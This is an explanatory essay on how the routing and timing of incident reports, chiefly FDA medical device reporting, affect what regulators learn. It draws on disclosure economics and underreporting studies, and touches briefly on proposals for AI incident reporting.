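# How the Routing and Sequencing of Incident Reports Shapes What Regulators Learn

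## Reporting routes and who hears first

Incident reporting means telling an authority about events in which a product harmed someone or nearly did. Aviation, medicine, nuclear power, rail and software security all have some version of it. Regulators depend on these reports because they almost never see the event themselves. A nurse, a pilot or a customer sees it, and the account often passes through other people before it reaches the regulator. In many industries, the company that made the product hears first. That company may then decide whether the event meets the legal test for a report, when to send one, and how to describe what happened.

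A reporting route is the path a report takes from the person who notices an incident to the regulator. The American rules for medical devices set one out in unusual detail. According to its own history, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required device makers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions since December 1984. In 1990, according to the FDA's 2014 rule *Medical Device Reporting*, Congress required hospitals to report deaths to both the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. Those requirements still apply. The FDA now receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

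### The medical device route

Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), applies to hospitals, nursing homes, surgical centres and outpatient clinics, but not to doctors' offices. When medical staff at a hospital learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, the hospital has ten working days to tell the FDA and the maker. If the patient survives with a serious injury, the hospital has the same ten days but reports only to the maker, or to the FDA if it does not know who the maker is. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* page, hospitals do not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, but they may.

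The maker's duty is wider. The Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, in the text current in June 2026, gives a maker 30 calendar days to tell the FDA once it learns, from any source, that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline covers malfunctions that would be likely to do so if they happened again. The deadline shortens to five working days in two situations. The first is when the FDA has asked in writing for reports of that kind, which presupposes that the FDA already knows there is something to ask about. The second is when the maker has learned that an event calls for remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, which depends heavily on how the maker interprets its own data.

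A hospital passes on what it reasonably knows and need not investigate further. The maker has to fill the gaps in the hospital's report, investigate the event and evaluate the cause. This makes engineering sense because the maker knows the design and can often get the device back, but it also means that the company with the most to lose writes the explanation of what caused the event.

In principle, the FDA could check makers' filings against summaries that hospitals send it directly. Each hospital's summary is due by 1 January and covers the deaths and serious injuries the hospital reported in the preceding year, with a short description of each and a note of where the report went. But a summary may arrive many months after an injury, and it omits any event the hospital never reported.

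### Where one pump injury can go missing

In an invented case, an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, stops on Monday 2 March 2026 without sounding an alarm. It was delivering the drug that maintained the blood pressure of a patient with sepsis. Her blood pressure collapses, but staff revive her and she survives. The event counts as a serious injury because it threatened her life.

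The pump's role may well go unnoticed. Patients with sepsis deteriorate for many reasons, and a nurse who restarts the pump while calling for help may never connect it to the deterioration. Or she may think she set the pump wrongly and blame herself. Part 803 counts user error among the ways a device can contribute to an injury. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) explains that such errors often reflect problems with the labelling, user interface or design. But the rule only helps if somebody considers the pump at all.

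If the nurse does make the connection, the hospital is legally aware from that moment, but the news still has to reach whoever files the forms. It can easily stop in the equipment workshop, where a technician replaces a battery and sends the pump back to the ward, and nobody tells the manufacturer. If the same thing happened in a doctor's office, nobody there would have a duty to report it to anyone.

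Suppose instead that the hospital's report reaches the maker on 16 March, the last permitted day. The maker's staff must then decide whether the event is reportable. They may leave it unreported if they have information that would lead a person qualified to make a medical judgement to reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to the injury. Physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers all qualify, and the regulation does not require them to be independent of the maker. If the patient had severe sepsis, such a person could easily attribute the injury to the illness. The maker must keep its reasoning on file, and FDA staff may inspect the file, but they would have to visit and pick this case out from the rest.

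If the maker decides to report, it has until 15 April, so the FDA could first hear of the injury 44 days after it happened without anyone breaking the rules. Had the patient died, the hospital would have had to tell the FDA directly within 14 days. Any late reporting would add to the 44 days, and the FDA cannot tell that a deadline has passed for an event it doesn't know about. The start date can also be hard to establish, because the maker's time to report runs from the day any of its employees learns of a reportable event. If a sales representative hears about the injury on the ward on 2 March, the period starts that day, whether or not he tells a colleague.

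Finally, a report can arrive on time and still misdescribe what happened. The maker chooses the type of event (death, injury or malfunction), picks the problem codes and writes a narrative. The FDA's list has a code that fits this pump, "Pumping Stopped", but it also has "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem". In FDA data covering all devices from late April to late August 2026, the second code was the fourth most common. It appeared 72,988 times, compared with 28,872 for "Pumping Stopped". Many of those uses will be honest, because sometimes nobody finds a fault. But an analyst who searches for pumps that stop will miss a case filed under the second code instead.

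The hospital's own wording may not reach the FDA either. The maker must include the hospital's information in its filing, along with any corrections, but FDA guidance lets the maker decide whether to attach the hospital's report. Vague coding also seems to be common where makers bundle many events into one filing. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of such summary reports in *The BMJ*. In that study, 57% of the reports described an event without an identified device or use problem, and 11% wrongly gave the number of events as one, leaving nearly 12,000 events uncounted.

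### Four designs

The reporting route in the pump case is one of at least four that a regulator could set up. The routes differ in who hears first and in who can stop or rewrite the witness's account before it reaches the regulator.

| Design | Who hears first | Who decides whether the regulator hears | Who writes what the regulator reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer-first | The maker | The maker, applying the legal test | The maker |
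| Direct to a regulator | The regulator | The person or organisation reporting | The person or organisation reporting |
| Direct to a neutral body | A body with no power to punish | The neutral body | The person reporting, with identifying details removed |
| Parallel | The maker and the regulator, separately | The person or organisation reporting | The person or organisation reporting, and usually the maker as well |

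The pump injury is a manufacturer-first case. Software security usually works the same way, with researchers telling the vendor about a flaw privately before publishing. MedSun is a direct route to a regulator. The FDA (2026) describes it as a network of over 300 clinical facilities that send device reports to the agency through a secure online system. The standard example of a neutral body is NASA, which collects safety reports from aviation staff on behalf of the aviation regulator. Part 803 includes parallel reporting. The Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires importers to send reports of deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, with a copy to the manufacturer.

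Parallel reporting gives the regulator more than one account of the same event. The FDA keeps a separate record for each source, so if a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report one injury, its files hold four records. An analyst can compare these records, but one who only counts them will count four injuries instead of one.

A direct route to the regulator may also bring in few reports, because people with a faulty product mostly complain to whoever is nearest. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. A regulator that wants to hear first therefore has to work against habit. Wei and Heim note that regulators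 can also have reasons to avoid soliciting reports that might reflect badly on them, which is one argument for a neutral body.

### Routing, sequencing and the choices around them

Routing is the path a report takes and the people who handle it. Sequencing is the order in which parties learn of an incident and the time between each being told. Part 803 changes each without the other. The five-day rule changes only the timing, so the FDA hears sooner, but the maker still makes the reporting decision and writes the report. The distinction between a death and a serious injury also changes the route, because the hospital's own account of a death reaches the FDA without passing through the maker. Shortening the maker's deadline therefore doesn't reduce its control over the wording, and may make the first report less detailed.

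The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that deadlines which assume a finished root-cause analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. Phased reporting could avoid this. Wei and Heim suggest that it may suit severe AI incidents, with a short notice soon after discovery and the findings later. Device makers already have to send supplementary reports when they learn something they left out, but they may still take up to 30 days to file the first report.

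Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and sorted the design choices into seven dimensions:

- the policy goal, either learning from incidents or holding someone accountable
- who submits reports and who receives them
- the type of incident: safety, security or rights
- how far the risk has materialised, from a latent hazard through a near miss to actual harm
- whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary
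- whether reporters are named, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does afterwards, such as sharing the information, auditing or taking regulatory action

Routing falls mostly under the second of these. Sequencing has no entry of its own, which may reflect how little attention it gets. The list is mainly useful as a warning about evidence, because two systems with different routes nearly always differ in other ways too. NASA's aviation system has a neutral recipient, but it is also voluntary, removes names and largely keeps reports out of enforcement, so the route may explain only part of any success. The US rail regulator copied the model, again with NASA receiving the reports, but only 23 of 800 railroad companies joined, according to Wei and Heim.

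### What a regulator might want to learn

How well a reporting route works depends on what the regulator needs from it. If the regulator only needs to know that something happened, one report from anyone is enough, and speed matters more than polish. The manufacturer-first route looks poor by this standard, since in the pump case the report reached the FDA 44 days after the injury and depended on one company's judgement.

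Learning how often something happens is much harder, because it takes a fairly complete count of events and the number of devices in use. The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE, which it is folding into a new system covering all the products it regulates. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the change leaves reporting duties as they were. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* page warns that nobody can determine the incidence, prevalence or cause of an event from these reports alone. Its reasons include underreporting, inaccurate reports and a lack of information about how often people use the devices. A better reporting route might help with the first two problems, but it would not provide the missing information about use. The maker is better placed than any hospital to provide that,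 because it knows its sales.

The maker is also better placed to find out why the incident happened. It can take the pump apart, test it and compare the incident with complaints from other hospitals, while the ward knows only what happened at one bedside. But the maker may not write down everything it finds.

To judge whether a failure will recur, a regulator needs to hear about the occasions when it hurt nobody, since those are far more common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Part 803 requires the maker to report a malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again, but it doesn't require a hospital to tell the maker when a nurse spots a stopped pump in time. The maker may therefore never learn about a malfunction it would have to report. The Frontier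 Model Forum, whose members would be subject to such requirements in AI, argues that near misses should generally be reported voluntarily, because overly broad mandates would make serious signals harder to find. American hospitals already work under roughly that arrangement, so what the FDA can learn about recurrence depends a good deal on what ward staff choose to report.

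## What theory predicts when an interested party passes on the news

Suppose the FDA has heard nothing about a particular pump. Either nothing has gone wrong with it, or something has and the news hasn't reached the agency. Since about 1980, economists have studied what can be inferred from such silence, mostly between salesmen and buyers or managers and investors. Their models have a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who must act on whatever the sender chooses to pass on. For incident reports, the sender is usually the manufacturer and the receiver is the regulator.

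### Silence as an admission

The earliest result is optimistic because it predicts that the regulator will learn even the bad news. Suppose five makers' products have safety scores of 1 (the worst), 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each maker can prove its score, and the regulator knows that each maker knows its own. If they all stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, 3, so the makers with 4 and 5 gain by publishing. The silent makers now average 2, so the maker with 3 publishes too. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the maker with 2 publishes. The worst maker has no reason to publish, but the regulator can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

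Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version, and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument a year earlier. Milgrom's main example is a salesman who can conceal any of his data but can't falsify it, though he also mentions a regulated firm facing its regulator. The salesman's report must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as full disclosure would, or he would have disclosed everything. A buyer who understands this strategy is right on average, so if he were too optimistic about some products, he would have to be too pessimistic about others. Since the buyer is never too pessimistic, he can't be too optimistic either, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing data.

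The key condition is that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom notes that this amounts to letting the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Incident reporting doesn't meet that condition. Unravelling starts when senders with good news disclose it to set themselves apart. In incident reporting, the good news is that nothing happened, which a maker can't easily prove. The regulator therefore gets the same silence from the safest makers as from any that are hiding something.

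Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of observations. In one equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning), the salesman always shows the most favourable ones. The buyer correctly assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item he was shown, but he never sees the rest. The FDA is in a similar position because it has far more device reports than its staff could study closely.

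### When the sender may have nothing to report

Milgrom left open what happens when the buyer doesn't know how much data the salesman has. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, addressed that case for company managers. If investors think a manager may have no news, and a manager without news can't prove it, then a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* illustrates this with a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one, so buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive test.

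A sender can hide bad results when the regulator is unsure whether it has any. Suppose a product's safety score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the maker has a 50% chance of knowing it. An informed maker publishes any score above the regulator's estimate if nothing is published, and hides anything lower. The cut-off equals that estimate at about 41, so informed makers hide the worst 41% of results. If the regulator is 90% sure that the maker knows the score, the cut-off drops to 24. At 100% it drops to zero, which is Milgrom's result. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) likewise finds that this uncertainty leads to partial disclosure.

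A regulator can therefore get more disclosure by finding out what the maker knows, even if penalties stay the same. The American device rules do this for deaths, because hospitals also report them to the FDA, which can then notice if the maker doesn't. For serious injuries, the FDA normally has no other source to check whether the maker has failed to report.

The managers in Dye's model are free to keep quiet, whereas device makers have a legal duty to report. The model is most useful where makers still have discretion under that duty, especially in judging whether the device contributed to an injury.

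### What a regulator should infer from silence

Suppose 200 of 1,000 products are dangerous, so the prior chance of danger is 20%. The maker of a dangerous product sees a serious incident with probability 0.8, and the maker of a safe one with probability 0.1. So 160 dangerous products and 80 safe ones have an incident, while the remaining 40 dangerous products and 720 safe ones have none.

If makers forward every incident, the regulator hears nothing about 760 products, of which 40, or 5.3%, are dangerous. If makers forward half, chosen at random, the regulator also hears nothing about another 80 dangerous products and 40 safe ones, so 120 of the 880 unreported products, or 13.6%, are dangerous. If makers forward nothing, the lack of a report is uninformative, and the chance that a product is dangerous stays at 20%.

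Suppose a direct channel also catches 30% of incidents, independently of what the makers do. If makers forward half of incidents, both routes miss 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of them, and these stay hidden. The silent group then contains 96 dangerous products out of 844, or 11.4%.

| What reaches the regulator | Dangerous products with no report | Safe products with no report | Chance that a silent product is dangerous |
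|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Half, from makers, plus a 30% direct channel | 96 | 748 | 11.4% |
| Half, from makers | 120 | 760 | 13.6% |
| Nothing | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The chance of danger after a report is 67% (160 out of 240) whether makers forward all incidents or a random half. Random withholding therefore reduces only what the regulator can learn from silence. Selective withholding is worse. If makers still hold back 120 incidents, but all of them involve dangerous products, the chance of danger rises to 18.2% after silence and falls to 33% after a report. The regulator still receives 120 reports, so nobody could detect the difference by counting them.

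These figures also depend on the regulator knowing the forwarding rate. A regulator that believes makers forward everything, when they forward half, will put the danger at 5.3% instead of 13.6%. Reading the makers' reports more carefully won't correct this mistake, but a direct channel might, and that could matter more than the drop from 13.6% to 11.4%. In the example, the direct channel catches 72 of the 240 incidents. If the regulator checks those 72 against makers' filings and finds 36 of them there, it can estimate that makers forward about half.

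In the pump case, a report of a serious injury could lawfully take 44 days to reach the FDA, and during that time a maker with an incident looks the same as a maker without one. A regulator can therefore learn from silence only about events old enough for a report to be due.

A missing report affects the arithmetic in the same way whether a maker suppressed it or a nurse never connected the pump with the patient's collapse. But the remedies differ. A heavier fine on makers wouldn't make the nurse notice the pump, and models in which the sender chooses silence are of little use in her case.

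Finally, the 11.4% assumes that makers still forward half of their incidents after the direct channel opens, which they might not. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, studied how one sender's candour changes when the receiver gains another source. Under some conditions, if concealing or falsifying news is costly, more disclosure by one sender encourages more by the other. If disclosing verifiable news is costly instead, each sender discloses less when the other discloses more, and the receiver can end up worse off than before. Makers face both kinds of cost, since they risk penalties for concealing an incident and bear the investigation, paperwork and publicity that follow from reporting it. In the worked example, opening the channel leaves the regulator worse off if makers respond by cutting their forwarding rate from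 50% to below about 29%, but whether they would do so can't be predicted from theory alone.

The value of a second channel also depends on who uses it. In *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, Vaccari (2022) modelled biased senders who can misreport at a cost, and looked for an arrangement that informs the receiver without wasted effort and resists collusion. Once he ruled out needless complexity, only one arrangement qualified, and it was adversarial and public. This result supports parallel reporting mainly when the parties have opposed interests. An importer makes its money from the same device as the manufacturer, so its account is a weak check on the manufacturer's. An injured patient's account would fit the theory better.

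### News that passes through several hands

Incident reports often pass through a ward, a hospital's risk office and a manufacturer's complaints department before the regulator reads them. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) models such a chain, in which everyone may want to sway the final decision. Cheap talk means messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can verify, a definition that fits a narrative about a bedside event better than a test result.

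When each party responds to what it hears without randomising, adding intermediaries can't improve the information that gets through. The *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) shows that the more biased an intermediary is, the fewer outcomes the chain can support. The intermediaries' order in the chain makes no difference, though the model doesn't include delay. A regulator that took this literally would worry about whether the maker handles the report at all, not whether it does so before or after someone else. None of these results holds when parties randomise their messages, and an intermediary can then sometimes help.

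*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (Mahzoon, 2022) models a chain of people who can each conceal part or all of what they receive. Mahzoon proves that it is enough to study equilibria in which only the first person conceals anything. In the pump case, the hospital would leave out whatever it expected the maker to remove. An auditor could then find that the maker had passed on everything it received, even though the maker's preferences had shaped the report. Mahzoon also finds that when the final decision is a simple yes or no, such as whether to order a recall, a few pivotal intermediaries determine how much gets through, however long the chain is. The model assumes that everyone in the chain cares about that decision, which is more plausible for a maker's lawyers than for a busy nurse.

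Intermediaries may also make deals with the people they report on. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a production engineer who samples a worker's output and tells the employer how many pieces are faulty. If the employer can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, it can pay the engineer the same amount whatever he reports, and he has no reason to lie. But if the worker can reward the engineer secretly, the two do better by understating the faults and sharing the gain. In the extreme case, the employer sees only what is delivered, so it can't get the information at any price and has no use for an engineer.

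Tirole expected most of these hidden rewards to take forms other than money, and argued that long relationships help to sustain them. This weakens the case for relying on hospitals to report directly to the regulator. A hospital may depend on a pump maker for servicing, training and supplies for years, and its staff know the company's representatives. Direct reporting removes the maker's control over the wording but leaves that relationship in place. Tirole's remedies include shorter relationships and independent, mobile civil servants. The employer can also tie the engineer's pay to something connected with true quality, if it can later observe it. However, his direct evidence is thin. Part of it comes from Michel Crozier's studies of French workplaces, where foremen tended to side with their staff when management wanted information.

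In theory, receiving information through an intermediary can be better than receiving it directly. In an example from *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019), a chief operating officer wants information from a branch manager. If she can see the manager's decision directly, she can't credibly promise not to exploit what it reveals, so she learns nothing from the manager's behaviour. She learns more from a go-between who sees the decision and passes her only a recommendation. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* reaches a related conclusion about a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one. If the two officials have opposing biases, the senior official can filter the message so that the minister does better than by talking to the junior official directly.

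This resembles the reasoning behind a neutral body such as NASA's aviation reporting system. A pilot may not confess if they expect the regulator to act on the confession, and a recipient that removes names can make the regulator's restraint believable. This reasoning offers little support for routing reports through the maker, which usually has the same bias as anyone else with something to hide.

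### Lighter penalties for those who come forward

A regulator can also make silence less attractive. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) adds self-reporting to a standard model in which an authority catches only some harmful acts. For self-reporting to work, the penalty for reporting must be no higher than the penalty a silent offender should expect. If the authority catches 10% of offenders and fines them $1 million, a silent offender expects to lose $100,000. Offenders will therefore report if the penalty for doing so is just under $100,000, and deterrence barely falls because the offence still costs them about the same on average.

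Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains from self-reporting. The authority no longer has to detect the people who report, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. A direct channel strengthens the scheme because it raises the chance of detection. With detection at 30%, the authority could fine people who report almost $300,000 and they would still prefer reporting to staying silent.

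But the regulator controls only part of what a report costs the maker. Suppose that news of the incident would also cost the maker $5 million in lawsuits and lost sales, however it came out. Even with full amnesty, reporting costs $5 million. Staying silent has an expected cost of $600,000, from a 10% chance of losing the $5 million and paying the $1 million fine. If the chance of detection stayed at 10%, the regulator would have to raise the fine for concealment above $45 million to make reporting the less expensive choice. Protection from lawsuits could also change the maker's choice, which is one attraction of the safe harbours that some people propose for AI developers.

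The theory also deals with people reporting their own harmful acts, which they presumably know about. But a device maker often doesn't know whether its product caused an injury, so very large fines give it a reason to report almost everything.

### Too many reports, and the case for an expert filter

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, analysed that problem for banks, which must tell the authorities about transactions that may involve money laundering. A bank can never be certain whether a transaction is laundering, and it can't fit everything it knows into a short report. Monitoring transactions and filing reports both cost it money. The authorities fine it for failing to report a transaction that they later prosecute as laundering, but never for reporting an innocent one. No one can reconstruct how suspicious the transaction looked at the time.

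Takáts's formulas, with invented numbers, show what happens as fines rise. Suppose 20% of transactions are laundering, and the bank's monitoring gives the right signal 80% of the time. Monitoring a transaction costs $1,000, and filing a report costs another $1,000. The authorities uncover the truth for 10% of the transactions the bank doesn't report.

A transaction that looks clean still has a 5.9% chance of being laundering. If the bank doesn't report it, the chance of a fine is 10% of that, or 0.59%. Once the fine exceeds $170,000, the expected penalty is more than the $1,000 cost of filing, so the bank reports clean-looking transactions along with suspicious ones. A fine below $82,500 is too small to make monitoring worthwhile if the authorities keep investigating at the same rate. The bank monitors transactions and reports just the suspicious ones only when the fine is between those two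 figures. A reported transaction then has a 50% chance of being laundering. When the bank reports everything, that chance falls to 20%, which the authorities already knew.

Takáts calls the resulting pattern an information Laffer curve. As fines increase, prosecutions first rise and then fall back to their level without fines. Society is then worse off than without fines, because banks are paying to monitor and file with no gain in prosecutions. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because greater harm leads the authorities to investigate more, which already increases the pressure on banks to report.

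His remedies include lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee would discourage weak reports, which make the others harder to pick out, and the authorities could return the money to the industry as a whole.

The American figures he collected fit the theory. Fines and restitution grew sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports filed by banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But these are national totals over a few years, and prosecutors' priorities may have changed after the attacks of September 2001.

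Better evidence from Italy is less alarming. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, particularly when the authorities followed them with an intervention, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which pressure does damage only past a certain point, because the Italian banks may not have reached that point. But the result counts against assuming that any increase in enforcement will overwhelm the regulator with useless reports.

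The problem of crying wolf is the best theoretical argument for letting a maker hear about incidents first and decide which to forward. If the maker uses its technical knowledge to forward only the cases that matter, the regulator may learn more than it would from every ward's raw notes. The same argument applies to telling a software vendor about a flaw first, though there it also depends on how quickly vendors patch.

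The argument assumes that the filter wants to report accurately. Takáts treats banks as honest informants that have no stake in protecting launderers and stay quiet only because of costs. A device maker does have a stake, because it is reporting on its own product. In Milgrom's model of a receiver with limited attention, an interested sender forwards the most favourable items, whereas Takáts's banks forward the most suspicious ones. Both send a short set of reports, so the regulator may have trouble telling which kind of selection it is getting. A maker is probably a decent filter for minor malfunctions, since there are many of these and it has little reason to hide them. It is much less reliable for an injury that could lead to a recall.

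## Counts of incidents that never reached the regulator

A reportable incident may never reach the regulator because the manufacturer doesn't hear about it or doesn't pass it on. The regulator can't calculate the share of incidents missing, known as underreporting, from its own files, because they contain only the reports it received. Researchers have therefore compared those files with outside records, including hospital surveys, court records, recalls and an engine maker's database. Depending on the industry and method, they found that anywhere from under 1% to more than 90% of incidents reached the regulator.

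### Following device problems out of the hospital

The most informative study of reporting routes is *Medical Devices* (1986), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It covers problems that American hospital staff had with devices during 1984. The auditors surveyed a nationally representative sample of community hospitals, and 1,651 of the 2,038 replied. They asked about ten types of device, including infusion pumps, heart valves and anaesthesia machines, and about the most significant problem staff had experienced with them. If a hospital had told an outside organisation about the problem, the auditors contacted that organisation, then whoever it had told, and so on until the report reached the FDA or went no further.

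The sample implied 1,175 problems nationally, give or take 115, counting one per hospital. Chelimsky (1987), in testimony to Congress also titled *Medical Devices*, said that hospitals had reported 593 of these, or 51%, to someone outside the hospital. Manufacturers had 12% of the problems in their central files, and the FDA had less than 1%.

The auditors chose devices that experts considered troublesome, and many of the problems were minor. Only 9% involved an injury, and another 37% could have caused a serious injury or death, so the survey doesn't show that the FDA missed 99% of the events that would be reportable today. But hospitals were less likely to report a problem to anyone outside if it had injured a patient, and the one death in the survey was among the problems they didn't report outside the hospital.

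Staff seem to have reported problems more to get devices repaired than to warn of danger. They were almost twice as likely to report a problem if the device was under a warranty, service contract or exchange agreement, and least likely if they attributed the problem to wear. They also reported design flaws more readily than errors in use. About 83% of the reports were oral, so a manufacturer that wanted to pass on the hospital's own words would often have had no written report to copy.

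### Losses before and after the maker hears

Out of every 100 problems in the GAO survey, about 49 never left the hospital. Roughly another 39 left it but never reached a maker's central files, and at least 11 reached those files but not the FDA's. (This takes the 12% as a share of all the problems. If it was a share only of those sent to makers, even fewer reached the files.)

Most of the lost reports therefore stopped before they reached the manufacturer's head office. Over half of the reports in the manufacturers' channel went only to regional offices, and 12% went to independent distributors, which had no duty to pass them on. A rule that made head offices forward every report they received would have raised the FDA's share from under 1% to 12% at best, so GAO expected only a slight improvement from the December 1984 reporting rule.

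As a proportion of what arrived, though, the largest loss was at the maker. Around half of the problems were reported outside the hospital, and about a quarter of those reached central files, but fewer than one in twelve of those in the files reached the FDA. Makers had no duty to forward problems for nearly all of 1984, so the low share isn't evidence that anyone broke a rule, but it shows how little a regulator learns when forwarding is left to the maker.

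Evidence from after the rule took effect is harder to interpret. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) found that in any given year since 1985, only about 25% of the makers that the FDA expected to report had done so. The auditors couldn't accurately determine how many of the rest were breaking the rule.

Recalls partly solve this problem, because by the time of a recall somebody has found a defect. GAO's *Examination of Selected Medical Device Recall Cases* reported that almost half of class I recalls, the most serious kind, had no associated device report. Some of the manufacturers may have had nothing to report, because a factory test or an FDA inspection can uncover a defect before it hurts anyone.

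Cooper and colleagues (2013) searched news coverage and federal court records for injuries from errors in robotic surgery, then checked the FDA's database for matching reports, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: Robotic Surgery Complications Are Underreported*. Between January 2000 and August 2012, the database held 245 complications, including 71 deaths. KFF Health News' *As Robot-Assisted Surgery Expands, Are Patients And Providers Getting Enough Information?* adds that eight of the cases the team found were not properly reported, including five that were never reported.

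Five missing reports prove that injuries went unreported, but they can't show how often, because journalists and lawyers pick out severe and disputed cases and most surgical injuries never become news or a lawsuit. The five cases by themselves also don't show where reporting failed, since a report could have stopped at the hospital or at the maker. The maker plainly knew about the injury if the patient had sued it, but might not have known if the patient had sued only the surgeon.

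The count of 245 should also be treated with caution. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* cites an analysis by Alemzadeh and colleagues that found 10,624 robotic-surgery reports in MAUDE for 2000 to 2013. Most were malfunctions, but they included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, together more than six times the number Cooper's team counted. The later analysis covered 17 more months, which may include many late filings, and the two teams may have searched differently. If one search can miss reports that another finds, some reports that seem to be missing may be in MAUDE but hard to find.

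### Estimating what is on neither list

Matching two lists shows which incidents are missing from one of them. Capture-recapture also estimates how many are missing from both. Biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations by marking and releasing some animals, then checking what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose a maker's complaint file contains 60 incidents, an independent set of hospital records contains 40, and 12 appear in both. The maker has 12 of the hospitals' 40, or 30%. If those 40 are typical, the maker also has about 30% of all incidents, so the total is about 200 (60 × 40 ÷ 12). The two lists contain 88 different incidents, which leaves about 112 on neither.

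The estimate fails if one list feeds the other, as happens in a manufacturer-first route. Suppose there were 200 incidents, and the manufacturer heard of 60 and forwarded 40 to the regulator. All 40 are on both lists, so the formula gives 60 × 40 ÷ 40, or 60. An analyst would conclude that the manufacturer had heard of every incident and that two-thirds had reached the regulator, when only 20% had.

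A few direct reports don't correct this. If the maker had forwarded 30 of the regulator's 40 reports and happened to know of two of the other ten, the overlap would be 32 and the estimate 75. The estimate can also be too high. This happens if people who have told one party don't bother to tell the other, because the lists then overlap less than they would by chance. It also happens if the analyst fails to recognise that two records describe the same event, which is an easy mistake when a neutral body has removed the names.

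| How the lists of 60 and 40 came about | Incidents found on both | Estimated total (true total: 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12 | 200 |
| The maker supplied all 40 of the regulator's reports | 40 | 60 |
| The maker supplied 30, and hospitals sent ten directly | 32 | 75 |
| People who told one party seldom told the other | 6 | 400 |
| Independently, but the analyst missed four matches | 8 | 300 |

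To find unreported workplace injuries, researchers match the injury logs that American employers keep with claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers treatment and lost wages. A paid claim with no entry in the log is good evidence that the log is incomplete. But in many states the employer also files the report that starts the claim, so an injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor may appear in neither record. Capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between the two records to estimate how many injuries both miss, would then tend to give too low a number.

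The same caution applies when a regulator uses direct reports to estimate how much makers forward. If hospitals report mainly the dramatic cases, and makers also forward mainly those, makers will appear to forward a larger share of incidents than they do. Injuries that nobody connected with the product will be missing from any list built from people's reports. If a nurse never suspected the infusion pump, the injury would also have been missing from the GAO's 1,175 problems, because the auditors could only ask staff about problems they had noticed.

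### Voluntary direct reporting also misses most events

Drug side effects are a useful comparison because many countries let doctors report them to a national or regional centre without going through the manufacturer. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) pooled 37 studies from 12 countries, each of which had looked intensively for drug reactions in a group of patients. For each study, it calculated the percentage of reactions that had never reached the relevant reporting scheme. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

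Intensive monitoring picks up mild and familiar reactions that a doctor might reasonably not report, so the figure for serious reactions matters more. It is only slightly better, with a median of 85% unreported in 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. Five general-practice studies suggested that more serious reactions were reported more often, with 80% of them unreported against 95% of all reactions. In five hospital studies, however, the median for the more serious reactions was 95%.

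Readers can learn almost nothing about reporting routes by comparing the 94% for drugs with the 99% for devices, because the studies counted different events in different countries and decades. The review does show that a voluntary scheme can lose most serious events even when reports don't have to go through a manufacturer. The GAO survey suggests the same. Hospital staff in 1984 could report device problems directly to the FDA, or through a programme that the United States Pharmacopeia ran for it, but they hardly ever did, and more than half didn't know they could.

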